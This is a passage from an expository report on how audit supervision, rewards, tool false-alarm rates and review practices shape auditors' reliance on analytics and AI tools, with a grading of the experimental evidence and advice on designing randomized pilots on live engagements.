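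Haduong and Smith found that people with money at risk changed their answers more often (16.3% of decisions, compared with 11.6%) but did not become more accurate. These figures don't fully support their conclusion that high stakes lead to more appropriate reliance. The effects are also tiny, about 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1. Effects this small are very unlikely to produce such low p-values in a comparison of 85 people, so the tests probably treated each decision as an independent observation, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Participants could also check the advice only against the review's text. Haduong and Smith cite a survey of managers in which Gazit and colleagues found that the pressure of responsibility overrode logical reasoning and made reliance on AI less appropriate.

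The hours spent on a needless test are recorded immediately, but an audit firm may never discover that an auditor wrongly accepted a tool's result showing no problem. Supervisors who judge by outcomes therefore tend to see the harm from doubting a tool's results more often than the harm from accepting them.

Audit supervisors seem to punish doubt that finds nothing. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer review the evidence in *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, a working paper that preceded their 2022 article in *The Accounting Review*. They use the term "costly skepticism" for appropriate doubt that uses up time or goodwill but does not identify a misstatement. In earlier research by Brazel and others, supervisors discouraged it even when they agreed it was appropriate, and junior auditors knew they would. Most doubts end this way because misstatements are rare. The working paper cites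 a study of 160 audit samples in which nearly 60% contained no misstatement. In the paper's own experiment, 26% of the auditors had never detected a material misstatement.

Suppose one alarm in six is real and each auditor follows up ten alarms, as the firm wants. The chance that all ten are false is (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16%. A supervisor who judged only by results would mark down roughly one in six of these auditors, and those marked down would learn to dismiss alarms.

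### Accountability for the process

A supervisor who judges the process asks what evidence the auditor had at the time and whether it supported the decision. This removes luck from the evaluation, and it should lead the auditor to check more, because they will need evidence to justify the decision. But an auditor can also satisfy the supervisor with a file that only looks thorough.

Writing down good reasons may not protect the auditor either. Brazel and his co-authors report that supervisors did not reward auditors for doubts that turned up no problem, even when the auditor had got their approval before doing the extra work or had explained the overrun in the budget file. Asking auditors for reasons will therefore change little unless the firm also changes how supervisors use those reasons.

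The Journal of Accountancy describes two experiments in which experienced auditors acted as external reviewers of a hypothetical audit. They rated the work lower in quality when the team had used data analytics than when it had used traditional procedures, although both gave the same level of assurance. The researchers attribute this to an effort heuristic, the habit of judging quality by how much effort the work seems to have taken. An intervention in the second experiment reduced reviewers' reliance on this heuristic. According to the abstract of the published article, *Auditing with data and analytics* (2023), audit firms hesitate to make full use of these approaches because they are unsure how external reviewers will evaluate them.

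Firms also feared regulatory scrutiny because the standards did not explicitly address technology, according to *The effects of person-specific, task, and environmental factors on digital transformation* (Barr-Pulliam, Brown-Liburd and Munoko, 2022). The PCAOB's 2024 amendments and the IAASB's proposals now address technology explicitly, which may ease that fear.

Jurors, by contrast, seem to favor the use of analytics. In *The effects of the internal control opinion and use of audit data*, a study of how jurors assign blame after an audit failure, jurors took the use of analytics as a sign of higher audit quality and were less likely to find the auditors negligent. Auditors might therefore repeat a tool's work by hand if they are thinking about an inspector, or prefer to point to an advanced tool if they are thinking about a lawsuit, regardless of whether the output was right.

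Expecting a review can also change how people respond to information about a tool. In the house-valuation experiment, seeing the 90% accuracy rate made participants rely more on the algorithm only when no loan officer was going to examine the valuation.

Managers may also judge a test by who prepared it. In an experiment that NC State reported in May 2026, managers considered senior auditors more competent if they had previously consulted data analytics specialists, but relied less on the analytics work those seniors then did alone. The abstract of the paper, *Can Prior Consultations with Specialists Backfire on Auditors?*, suggests that a known history of consultation may signal dependence on specialists. The researchers fear that this reaction will discourage consultation among the auditors who most need it.

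Some caution would be reasonable if a specialist had done the difficult parts of the earlier work. A manager can check this by asking the senior to explain the current test. If managers rely on the senior's history instead, a senior who doesn't understand a tool is safest keeping quiet and accepting its output.

### A supervisor's stated concern

A partner's remark at the planning meeting takes little effort and reaches the whole team. Auditors learn from it which error the partner fears, so they know what to look for and what the partner will forgive.

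In *Is sophistication always better?*, Koreff and Perreault (2022) studied how such a remark combines with a firm's promotion of its tools. They had noticed that firms may advertise a tool's sophistication to overcome auditors' resistance to using it. The participants were 84 external auditors recruited by one of the researchers through a professional network, according to Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment*.

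Each auditor made a preliminary judgment of how reasonable management's fair value for a client's business unit was. If the unit is worth too little, the client has to write down its goodwill, which is the part of an acquired company's price that exceeds the value of its identifiable net assets. Management had concluded that no write-down was necessary, but the case contained seeded errors and inconsistent assumptions indicating that management's fair value was too high.

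The auditors also read that the engagement partner thought previous audits had been either too skeptical or not skeptical enough, and that the analytics tool was either more or less sophisticated than others on the market. Everything else was the same.

When the partner had complained of too much skepticism, auditors whose tool was described as more sophisticated gave too much weight to evidence that supported the client's value, while those whose tool was described as less sophisticated did not. When the partner had complained of too little skepticism, the description of the tool made no difference.

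The researchers call this a halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality spreads to others that may be unrelated. The auditors' expectations of their own evaluation explain the effect. With the sophisticated tool, they expected the partner to evaluate them more favorably if they reached the conclusion the client preferred, apparently because the tool's reputation made that conclusion feel safer to defend. The researchers argue that when the partner worried about missed misstatements, the auditors' fear of a loss dominated, and a better tool offered no protection from it.

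In Ulla and Commerford's experiment, by contrast, the more flattering description led auditors to challenge management more when forecasts diverged. Praising a tool may therefore strengthen whichever conclusion the auditor already has a reason to reach, although two experiments with different cases are not enough to establish that.

The results give less guidance on what a partner should tell a team. Neither the abstract nor Accounting Today's article gives group averages or p-values. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 21 auditors, so the study could have missed a moderate effect of the tool's description when the partner wanted more skepticism. Accounting Today describes no group without a stated concern, so the warning about too little skepticism may have protected the auditors, or the complaint about too much may have caused all the harm. And since management's value was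 too high in every version, the study doesn't show how auditors with a worried partner would have treated a sound one.

Some evidence suggests that a supervisor's preferences can counteract a bias. The American Accounting Association's *Impact of First Impressions and Supervisor Preferences on Auditor Risk Judgments* summarizes an experiment by Holderness and colleagues (2022) with 124 practicing auditors. The researchers expected a good first impression of a client's staff to make auditors less objective, and found that a supervisor's preference for an effective audit reduced the influence of first impressions on their risk judgments. The experiment did not involve an analytics or machine-learning tool.

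A partner can use these results by stating a specific concern and giving the team something to check, rather than telling them to be tougher in general. For example, the partner could say, "Last year we accepted a valuation without checking its growth rate, so compare this year's rate with the signed orders." A complaint about needless work should be equally specific, such as one about a type of alarm that turned out to be false every time. Telling the team it has been too hard on the client gives auditors a conclusion to defend before they have looked at the evidence.

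### Rewards for justified doubt

Rewarding auditors for raising doubts, even when they uncover no problem, could help if supervisors punish such doubts. But Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer tested a single reward on 112 audit seniors and found that it could backfire.

Each senior read that they were in their first year on the engagement and that, during interim testing, they had followed up a reasonable doubt without finding a misstatement. Half then read that they had received a good evaluation for this work, and half a middling one. All of them then tested the client's sales in a case like the one Li and colleagues used, where sales had grown while non-financial measures fell. The fall was small, moderate or severe, so a senior using the evidence well would have investigated more when the fall was larger.

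The rewarded seniors saw the good evaluation as a better result than they had expected, which reduced their skepticism about the sales. The researchers explain this as a wish to avoid risking what they had gained. Audit firms rank staff against one another, and another budget overrun might take away a senior's new advantage. The rewarded seniors did not expect a second reward, however skeptical they were. They recognized that a severe fall was inconsistent with the client's sales, but they did not investigate more as the fall became worse and were less willing to tell their manager about a severe one.

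This evidence is indirect because the effect operates through the seniors' own ratings of the reward. The researchers also expected the reward to motivate some seniors but found no evidence that it did. Still, the setting is common, since auditors often work for supervisors they barely know. The working paper cites research in which people who had not worked on an engagement the year before contributed about half of its hours.

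Consistency may make a reward credible. In the working paper, seniors whose supervisors had regularly rewarded justified doubt were more motivated to be skeptical, but this did not cancel the harmful effect of the single reward. The abstract of the published version, reproduced by NC State (2021), reports a stronger result, that a supervisor who consistently rewarded costly skepticism made auditors less risk-averse and more skeptical. That experiment had 71 accounting students, half of whom read that their supervisor consistently supported such skepticism. Students have little experience of real evaluations, so they may have believed in that support more readily than a senior would.

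Clients can also discourage auditors from pursuing their doubts. The University of Florida (2025) described research in which young auditors found a client's lack of cooperation suspect but were anxious about following it up. Experienced client managers who were deliberately misreporting were more likely to be uncooperative, and they correctly expected this to discourage scrutiny. An auditor may therefore drop a tool's correct alert after one unpleasant conversation. Supervisors can make this less likely by joining the next conversation, which may do more than a good evaluation months later.

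Whether supervisors reward doubt depends partly on the people above them. Brazel and his co-authors asked 127 audit supervisors to evaluate a subordinate whose doubt was justified but fruitless. Supervisors gave higher evaluations if they thought their own superiors would reward them for doing so, or if they had more experience of workplaces where people consult one another. Brazel told NC State that a willingness to suspend judgment also mattered, since supervisors who have it understand that most red flags have innocent explanations. These are correlations, but they suggest that a firm should start with partners, since a manager whose partner looks only at hours has little reason to praise a subordinate whose doubts took extra time.

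The researchers also suggest adding training cases in which the right follow-up finds nothing. Firms usually teach skepticism with cases that contain a misstatement, so auditors learn that well-founded doubt always finds one. The new cases would let juniors practice raising doubts that turn up nothing, and let supervisors practice rewarding them for it.

### When most alarms are false

In *Data Analytics and Skeptical Actions*, Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020) gave practicing auditors red flags from data analytic tools with different false-positive rates. The auditors were less skeptical toward the red flags when false positives were more frequent. Consistent rewards significantly increased their skepticism, but not when false positives were frequent and further investigation was less likely to find a misstatement.

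This example shows why a reward might stop working. Suppose a ledger contains 10,000 correct journals and 50 misstated ones, and a tool flags 40 of the misstated ones. At the earlier costs, the firm wants auditors to follow up any flagged journal that has more than a 4.8% chance of being misstated.

Suppose an auditor loses 1 point in an annual evaluation for a needless test and gains 4 for finding a misstatement. If p is the chance that an alarm is real, following it up raises the auditor's expected score only if 4p is greater than 1 − p, so p must exceed 20%. A reward that cancels half of the penalty for a needless test lowers this threshold to 11%.

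| Correct journals flagged | False alarms | Real alarms | Chance that an alarm is real | Auditor follows up without the reward | Auditor follows up with the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 40 | 29% | Yes | Yes |
| 2% | 200 | 40 | 17% | No | Yes |
| 5% | 500 | 40 | 7% | No | No |

The firm would want follow-up in every row. The reward is large enough to prompt it in the second row but not in the third. A larger reward would work there too, but if it cancelled the whole cost, auditors would have no reason to ignore even flimsy alarms. The reward should therefore depend on why the auditor did the test, not merely on whether it was done.

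Another approach is to improve the tool, and Barr-Pulliam and colleagues stress calibrating tools to reduce false positives. This usually means raising the score at which the tool flags a journal, which also makes it miss more misstatements. Suppose a stricter setting cuts the false alarms from 500 to 100 and the real ones from 40 to 30. If auditors followed up every alarm, the total cost would fall from 700 to 500. If they ignored the alarms under the looser setting, as in the last row, all 50 misstatements would get through, at a cost of 1,000. Under the stricter setting, 23% of the alarms would be real, which is enough for the auditor to follow them up even without a reward.

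The abstract by Barr-Pulliam and colleagues gives no false-alarm rates or number of participants, so a firm cannot tell from it how many false alarms are too many. It also doesn't show that the auditors were wrong to be less skeptical, since an alarm from a tool that is usually mistaken deserves less attention. Brazel's curriculum vitae, which covers work up to 2025, still lists the paper as unpublished. It also lists an unpublished study of whether auditors respond differently when they read a tool's hit rate instead of its false positives. Auditors may react differently to reading that one alarm in six is real than to reading that five in six are false, although the two statements are equivalent.

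### What a reviewer should ask to see

Reviewers tend to look at departures from the tool because they take time and need explaining. In the earlier case of 200 all-clears, the auditors overrode the tool 43 times and accepted its output 157 times. A reviewer who read only the 43 overrides would find that 34 were needless tests and would probably tell the team to trust the tool more. But all 21 misstatements the team missed were among the acceptances. If the reviewer instead re-tested 43 of the acceptances at random, they would find about six of those misstatements.

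If reviewers examine only the cases where auditors override a tool's output, auditors learn that they don't have to justify accepting one. Reviewers should therefore ask for the reasons behind a sample of both acceptances and overrides.

| Decision | A reason the reviewer can check | A reason that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an all-clear | The delivery note shows that the goods left before year-end | The score was low |
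| Tested an item despite an all-clear | The journal comes from a new subsidiary, and nobody has tested the tool on its data | It looked odd |
| Followed up an alarm | A payroll clerk posted the entry to revenue | The tool flagged it |
| Dismissed an alarm | The login record shows that the Sunday date came from a server in another time zone | It was the same last year |

The reviewer can also read the reason and record whether the decision was justified before learning what the extra testing found. That should make it harder to mark an auditor down for bad luck, but a firm should test whether it works, because supervisors' tendency to judge by outcomes seems hard to change. Brazel's curriculum vitae lists a 2019 article subtitled "A Replication and a Failed Attempt at Mitigation". The firm can also charge justified follow-up to a separate budget line, so the extra hours do not count against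 the auditor.

The reviewer should also ask what the partner told the team before the work began. If the partner had complained about too much skepticism, the reviewer should look first at the tool outputs and other evidence that the team accepted in the client's favor. If the partner had complained about too little skepticism, the reviewer should check whether the proposed adjustments have support beyond the partner's concern.

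## Judging whether a published effect is reliable and applies to real teams

Much of the research on explanations, prompts, reviewers and rewards consists of single experiments with about a hundred auditors. Before a firm adopts one of these interventions, it should ask whether the reported effect is likely to be real and whether it would hold on an engagement. Even if a writing exercise changes an auditor's next decision in a training room, for example, it may do nothing in the fifth week of the busy season.

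### A procedure for grading a study

A reviewer can grade an experiment by answering five questions.

1. Was the tool ever wrong? If it was always right, the experiment can show that people relied on it more, but not that they relied on it more appropriately.
2. Who took part? Auditors playing a role they hold at work are the best evidence. Students and online workers can respond differently, as when listing a procedure's weaknesses changed the ratings of seniors but not those of students.
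3. How many people were in each group? The size of the groups matters more than the total, because the researchers compare groups.
4. Did the researchers plan their tests before they saw the data? A dated public registration is the best proof. Warning signs are an effect that appears only in a subgroup and a result that depends on whom the researchers excluded.
5. Has another team repeated the result?

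Experiments with small groups can miss real effects. Suppose a bias lowers auditors' proposed adjustments by half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people's answers vary. An experiment needs about 63 auditors in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting it. To show that a remedy removes the bias, researchers have to compare the size of the bias with and without the remedy, which takes about 126 auditors in each of four groups, or roughly 500 in all.

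Studies with small groups also overestimate the effects they find. If the true effect is 0.4 standard deviations and each group has 25 people, the observed effect must be at least 0.57 to be statistically significant, so any significant result would overstate the true effect by more than 40%.

Choosing tests in advance prevents researchers from picking whichever one gives the best result. Commerford and Holman report that they chose their main comparison and a minimum plausible reading time before the analysis. The shortest version of the case had 3,290 words, which takes a fast reader about 11 minutes, so they removed the 13 of 112 people who finished sooner. They also removed one person who took about a week. But a planned test can still be a poor test of a claim, and theirs was a poor test of whether detail helps.

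### The auditor experiments, graded

The table applies the five questions to experiments on auditors. Group sizes marked "about" assume equal groups.

| Experiment | Was the tool ever wrong? | Who took part | People per group | The tests | Repeated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pike and colleagues, expectation before balance | No tool; the client's balance was always wrong | 59 seniors | 28 and 31 | Two groups, large gap | Earlier research found the bias |
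| Glover and colleagues, listing weaknesses first | The procedure was always weak | 84 seniors, 90 students | About 42 seniors | p < 0.001 for seniors | Bias: in a later experiment. Remedy: no |
| Bonner and Majors, pre-filled ratings | Yes, 14 of 19 old ratings were out of date | 111 staff | About 28 | Remedy: p = 0.13, two-sided | Bias: yes, by an overlapping team. Remedy: no |
| Commerford and colleagues, AI or human evidence | No | 170 seniors | About 42 | p = 0.02, or 0.16 without exclusions | Yes, by an overlapping team |
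| Commerford and Holman, detailed memo | No | 98 managers | 23 to 28 | Planned, but p = 0.09 two-sided for detail | Remedy: no |
| Ulla and Commerford, learning or static tool | No | 100 auditors | About 25 | p = 0.09, two-sided | Only in the same paper, with business graduates |
| Li and colleagues, building or inheriting a test | No | 173 seniors | 34 to 70 | p = 0.02 for extra testing, 0.13 for raising the warning sign | No |
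| Holmstrom, choosing a tool's inputs | No | 161 auditors | About 40 | Effect only in a subgroup | No |
| Peecher and colleagues, writing about strengths | No | Experienced auditors | Not in the summaries | Not in the summaries | Only in the same paper |
| Koreff and Perreault, partner's concern | The client's value was always too high | 84 auditors | About 21 | Not in the abstract | No |
| Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer, a single reward | No tool; the warning sign varied in severity | 112 seniors | About 19 | Indirect effect, through ratings | No |
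| Barr-Pulliam and colleagues, false alarms | Yes, the share of false alarms varied | Practicing auditors | Not in the abstract | Not in the abstract | No |

Only Bonner and Majors gave auditors a known mixture of right and wrong answers, and only Barr-Pulliam and colleagues varied how often a tool was wrong. A strength of these experiments is that nearly all the participants were auditors doing work they might do on an engagement. A common weakness is their small size. None of the experiments whose size is known had more than 173 auditors, well short of the 500 needed to show that a remedy removes a moderate bias.

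### What other experiments have repeated

A direct replication repeats an experiment with the same materials and measures on new people of the same kind, to test whether the first result was luck or a mistake. A conceptual replication tests the same idea with a different case, measure or kind of participant, to see whether the idea holds more widely. If a conceptual replication fails, however, nobody can tell whether the first result was wrong or the changes mattered.

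No unconnected team appears to have directly replicated any of the experiments in the table. Later experiments have supported three of the biases. *The Use Of Substantive Aggregate Analytical Procedures* also found the reliance on weak procedures with reassuring results that Glover and colleagues had found earlier. Both the 2018 and the 2025 study found harm from pre-filled workpapers, but Bonner and Majors worked on both, so a flaw in how they design their cases could affect both.

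The third repeated finding is that auditors who get little explanation give less weight to evidence from a system than to the same evidence from people. In the loan-loss case, the gap in proposed adjustments was $8.61 million when the bank's inputs were objective. Commerford and Holman changed the client, the estimate and the rank of the auditors, and found a gap of $6.44 million with the brief memo. This conceptual replication succeeded, but its estimate is imprecise, because their reported test statistic implies a plausible range from about $0.2 million to $12.7 million. Commerford worked on both experiments.

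Other teams add some independent support. Peecher and colleagues found that auditors discounted AI-supported advice after writing about their weakest skills. Aghazadeh and colleagues cite Cao, Duh, Tan and Xu (2022) among studies that found people discount algorithms when reporting to others, especially when inspection risk is high.

All three repeated findings concern errors. Most of the remedies, including the detailed memo, the guidance for pre-filled workpapers, the development memo and the writing exercise, are supported by only one study each. The motivation prompt has more support because Zhou tested it again after the work with Kadous, but Zhou took part in both studies. FM magazine's *Mitigating algorithm aversion for internal investment decisions* describes research in which explaining an algorithm reduced employees' aversion in decisions about people but not in other decisions,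 which is a reason to doubt that explanations remove aversion to a valuation.

A firm should judge how well confirmed a result is by counting experiments rather than documents, because a journal article, its working paper and the university's press release can all report the same study.

### Why people both avoid and prefer algorithms

People discount algorithms in some experiments and prefer them in others. According to *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026), the best-known results on each side come from different conditions. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people avoided algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. In their *Algorithm appreciation* experiments, Logg and colleagues (2019) found that people preferred algorithms.

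Whether a study finds a preference for algorithms or an aversion to them also depends on what it compares them with. Suppose people give a stranger's estimate a weight of 0.3, an algorithm's a weight of 0.5 and a qualified specialist's a weight of 0.7. The same people will appear to prefer algorithms if the comparison is with the stranger and to be averse to them if it is with the specialist. Auditors usually choose between a program and their firm's own specialists, so the comparison with a specialist is closer to their work.

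*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a synthesis in *Psychological Bulletin*, attributes much of the disagreement to how people see the task. It covers more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan. People tended to prefer AI when they thought it was more capable than humans and that the task did not call for personal treatment, as in forecasting a product's sales. Otherwise they tended to prefer humans. By that account, an auditor might readily accept a program's scores for 10,000 journals but resist its valuation of a one-of-a-kind patent. The loan-loss seniors' reactions fit the finding about capability, since those with evidence from the AI system worried more about its expertise.

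According to *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), experts in a field are often more averse to algorithms than other people are, so a preference found among the general public may not hold for a firm's partners.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analyzed 440 results from 76,142 people and found a slight average aversion to AI among consumers, of 0.21 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, if one person judged an AI and another judged a human, the person judging the AI would give the more favorable response about 44% of the time. They consider this aversion strongly dependent on context, quick to change and often an artifact of how researchers study it. A firm that finds a 2019 result on aversion should consider the study's age as well as its design.

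None of these comparisons shows whether people relied on the algorithm too much or too little. People who prefer a good algorithm's advice to a stranger's may still give it too little weight.

### What syntheses of human-AI work add

A meta-analysis combines many experiments statistically, which helps when individual experiments have small groups. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The same researchers' October 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis*, covers generative AI (AI that creates text, images or other content) and includes almost none of the earlier studies. They measure effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

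| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Results combined | 370 from 106 experiments | 1,955 from 420 papers |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI therefore helped people on average, but people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Only 171 of the 2026 results allow the comparison in the last row. Part of the shortfall may also come from the method, because choosing the higher of two imprecise scores sets the standard slightly too high.

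In the 2024 analysis, the effect of combining people and AI depended on which was better alone, a difference that matters to auditors but doesn't show in the average. The combination beat both when people were better (+0.46) and did worse than the AI when the AI was better (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. In judging hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. In identifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to follow the AI.

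By the same reasoning, auditors are most likely to improve on a tool in work they do well without it. Auditing standards prevent a firm from leaving the decision to the tool, so the firm may care most about how auditors using the tool compare with auditors working alone. Comparing them with the tool alone is also useful because it shows how many correct outputs the auditors override.

The two analyses reached different results on explanations. In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor displays of confidence made a detectable difference. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI that explained its answers (p = 0.002), but the researchers call this part exploratory and say that it cannot establish causes. Experiments with explanations may also differ from those without in other ways.

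Applying either average to a particular audit team would be a mistake, because more than 90% of the variation between results in both analyses reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. The 2026 analysis excludes simple predictive models and tools that researchers only pretended were working, so it leaves out many kinds of program that score journals, as well as experiments with a fictional tool such as Amadeus. AI agents also chose the studies and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage and call for larger independent checks.

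### Lay participants and simulated tools

Raees and Papangelis criticize the experiments that do measure appropriate reliance. Of the 22 they reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, about 45% used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise, and seven simulated the AI. The experiments were fairly large, averaging 309 participants, but few examined how reliance changes over time.

Experiments with crowd workers have almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses to the auditor experiments. They usually include wrong outputs and many participants, but the participants have little at stake and little relevant knowledge. A crowd worker judging a stranger's used car may have only the information on the screen, whereas an auditor can ask whether a journal entry makes sense for the client's business.

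Studies of lay participants probably overstate how common over-reliance is among experienced auditors. Raees and Papangelis cite research in which people without expertise relied more on AI, especially on complex tasks, and there is also evidence that experts are more averse to algorithms. Lay results may be closer to how first-year staff behave. Lay studies may also understate how much AI can help professionals, since Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that crowd workers gained less from it than other participants.

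A simulated tool makes mistakes where the researchers put them, often at a high and fixed rate. A real tool's mistakes tend to cluster, for instance in journals from a new subsidiary, so auditors may learn where to expect them. A study using a simulated tool would then underestimate how well auditors can tell right outputs from wrong ones. If the clusters are hard to see, the study would overestimate it.

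### How audit firms say they manage the risk

Experiments cannot show how firms use their tools. For *AI Use in Auditing*, Seethamraju and Hecimovic (2025) interviewed 14 people about this, mostly from the Big 4. They asked about four risks of relying on technology: loss of skills, automation bias, complacency and a false sense of competence.

The interviewees said their firms gave AI narrow tasks and seldom made a tool compulsory, partly because a tool can take years to handle the variety of real audits. A manager who chose not to use a tool had to explain why, and the firm used the answer to improve the tool. One interviewee said the firm avoided tools that worked like "huge black boxes", because clients would not accept them and the tools would not meet documentation standards. Several thought automation bias was a small risk because their tools only mapped data and did calculations.

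These accounts suggest that some experiments tested a use of AI that the firms had largely avoided. In the loan-loss and insurance cases, a system produces an independent value for a major estimate. The interviewees spoke more about using AI on large volumes of documents. One firm wanted AI to do the first pass on tests of operating expenses and an auditor to review its work, and it was building such processes on a platform with more than 10,000 users in 14 countries. Reviewing AI work in this way resembles the designs in which people see an answer before they form their own, so automation bias may be a bigger risk than the interviewees believed.

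The study is limited as evidence about reliance. Seven of the 14 interviewees were partners, who have an interest in describing their firms' controls favorably, and only one was an auditor below the rank of manager. The researchers did not observe any decisions or count how often auditors followed a wrong output. They chose interviewees for their knowledge rather than at random, and interviewed no clients. They acknowledge that the claims may appear optimistic and ask for evidence from other people, including audited companies. The interviews took place no later than 2024, so the tools and the firms' policies may have changed.

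### What a written case leaves out

An experimental case differs from a real audit engagement in five ways, each of which can bias a result. The direction of the bias often depends on whether the tool raises an alarm or gives an all-clear.

Participants usually make one judgment about a tool they have never used, whereas an audit team may use it for months. Repeated use will probably lower reliance if the tool makes visible mistakes. Aghazadeh and colleagues describe an experiment in which people forecasting the success of business students gave up on an algorithm more quickly than on a person after seeing both make mistakes, although the algorithm's errors were smaller on average. Wrong all-clears seldom come to light, so repeated use is more likely to increase reliance on all-clears. According to the theory of technology dominance, which Seethamraju and Hecimovic use, familiarity with a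 system increases reliance on it. A single judgment therefore probably understates how readily auditors will accept all-clears by the end of the year.

Most cases also have no reviewer. The research on inspection risk suggests that auditors may be more reluctant to rely on a tool at work than in a case. The house-valuation experiment is weak evidence of the opposite, because people without an accuracy rate relied on the algorithm more when a loan officer would read the result. But the loan officer was imaginary and created little pressure. Participants rated their concern about justifying the advice at 3.82 out of 7, compared with 3.44 when they were only deciding whether to sell. Leaving out the reviewer also makes individual mistakes look more serious than they would be, because a manager would catch some of them.

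Clients in these experiments also do not argue back. In the loan-loss case, management preferred not to adjust, but seniors could propose any amount without having to defend it to a finance director. The published adjustments are therefore probably larger than the same auditors would propose at work. Auditors may also be more reluctant at work to use a system's evidence against a client, since seniors in the experiment already thought such evidence would be harder to argue from. When the tool agrees with the client, pressure from the client would make auditors more likely to accept its output. Evidence that uncooperative clients discourage young auditors from following up their doubts supports both predictions, although that research did not test AI tools.

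A case may mention a tight budget, as the sales case did, but participants don't lose any hours. Experiments therefore probably overstate how much auditors will use remedies that take time, such as reading a longer memo or writing down a first view. Excluding fast readers adds to the overstatement. Commerford and Holman had a sound reason to remove people who could not have read the case, but real engagements include managers who skim the specialist's memo. If one manager in eight skims, the average benefit of a detailed memo will be smaller than the experiment suggests.

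Finally, the participants read a description of a tool instead of using one. In the loan-loss case, the two groups' evidence differed in little more than the words "AI system". An auditor who uses a program every week also knows its screens, past results and quirks, so the label should matter less. Written cases therefore probably overstate aversion to the label, which fits the conclusion by Zehnle and colleagues that resistance to AI is often an artifact of research methods. They probably also understate over-reliance caused by the software itself, because they have no field already filled with the tool's answer. Experiments on pre-filled workpapers show that auditors often leave such answers unchanged.

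## Testing an intervention on live engagements

To find out whether an intervention works outside a written case, a firm has to try it on its own engagements and compare it with the procedure it would replace.

### What firms' pilots measure now

Audit firms already run pilots, but mainly to check that a tool works. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) of the six largest UK firms, which reflects their 2024 answers, found that they often pilot a tool before deploying it fully. Some choose the pilot audits by industry, and some keep to lower-risk clients. Piloting on lower-risk clients limits the harm if something goes wrong, but the auditors probably see fewer warning signs than the teams that will use the tool later.

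In 2026, KPMG ran an AI audit of an unnamed FTSE 250 company alongside the conventional one, according to The Irish Times' *AI asked ‘better questions’ than KPMG accountants in pilot audit of effectiveness* (2026). More than 100 AI agents, programs that carry out several steps with little instruction, gathered evidence and drafted conclusions. KPMG did not rely on their work for its audit opinion. Its UK head of audit said the agents sometimes asked better questions than the accountants, but that a person had to step in when an agent failed to match a set of regulations to the company's documents.

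A parallel audit is a safe way to compare a tool's work with a team's. It doesn't show whether the team, if relying on the agents, would have followed up on their good questions and caught the failed match. To learn that, a firm has to compare teams that use the same tool under different procedures.

### The steps of a pilot

Suppose a firm finds that auditors who inherit data analytic tests often fail to pursue real warning signs. It wants to know whether a development memo would help.

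1. The firm states the error it wants to reduce, which here is under-reliance on correct alarms from inherited tests. An aim such as "better use of analytics" would be too vague, because almost any change could count as success.
2. It chooses one main measure, the share of auditors who follow up a real warning sign. It also tracks two things that might get worse, which are the share of wrong all-clears that auditors accept and the hours they spend.
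3. It randomly assigns whole engagement teams to work with or without the memo. Researchers call each group an arm.
4. Both arms work during the same months, and both do all the testing that the firm's methodology already requires, so no opinion depends on an untested procedure. The FRC's 2026 guidance describes a similar precaution for tools on limited release, where teams often perform the alternative procedures in full.
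5. Before seeing any results, the firm writes down what result would justify adopting the memo, and dates the document.
6. The firm compares the arms as it first assigned them. A team that never opened its memo still counts as a memo team, because some teams will ignore the memo after a full rollout too. If the firm adopts the memo, it keeps measuring.

### Why the firm must randomize whole teams

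If the firm gave the memo to only some members of a team, they would probably discuss it with the others, and their manager might start asking everyone about the weaknesses it lists. Suppose an intervention raises follow-up from 26% to 54%, but a third of the comparison group learns about it from teammates. Follow-up in that group would rise to about 35%, and the apparent gain would shrink from 28 percentage points to 19. The firm would need more than twice as many auditors to detect it. Some interventions, such as a partner's stated concern or a new review question, apply to a whole team anyway.

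Auditors who work for several clients can also carry a procedure from one team to another. The firm can reduce this by randomizing groups of engagements that share staff, such as all the audits of one partner. It should also pair groups with similar clients and staff experience and randomly assign one of each pair to the intervention, since chance could otherwise put most of the difficult clients in one arm.

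Letting teams volunteer would be easier, but volunteers may already be more careful or more interested in the tool. Any difference between them and the other teams might then have existed before the pilot.

### How many teams the pilot needs

The number of teams depends mainly on the smallest improvement the firm wants to be able to detect. In the experiment on inherited tests, NC State reported that 26% of auditors who inherited the charts wanted more testing, compared with 34% of those who also had a memo and 54% of those who had built the charts. The usual approximate formula for comparing two shares is:

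n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of auditors in each arm, p₁ is the share who follow up under the old procedure, and p₂ is the share under the new one. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, which is a 5% chance of finding a difference when the two procedures are equally good. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is as large as the firm assumed.

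To detect a rise from 26% to 34%, the firm needs about 510 auditors in each arm, since the part in square brackets is 0.417 and the squared difference is 0.0064. To detect a rise from 26% to 54%, it needs about 45 in each arm.

The formula assumes that auditors decide independently, but teammates share a client, a manager and a budget, so they tend to act alike. The intraclass correlation (ρ) measures this as the share of the total variation in behavior that comes from differences between teams. It is 0 if teammates are no more alike than other auditors, and 1 if they all behave identically. To allow for it, the firm multiplies the number of auditors by the design effect, where m is the number of auditors in a team:

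design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

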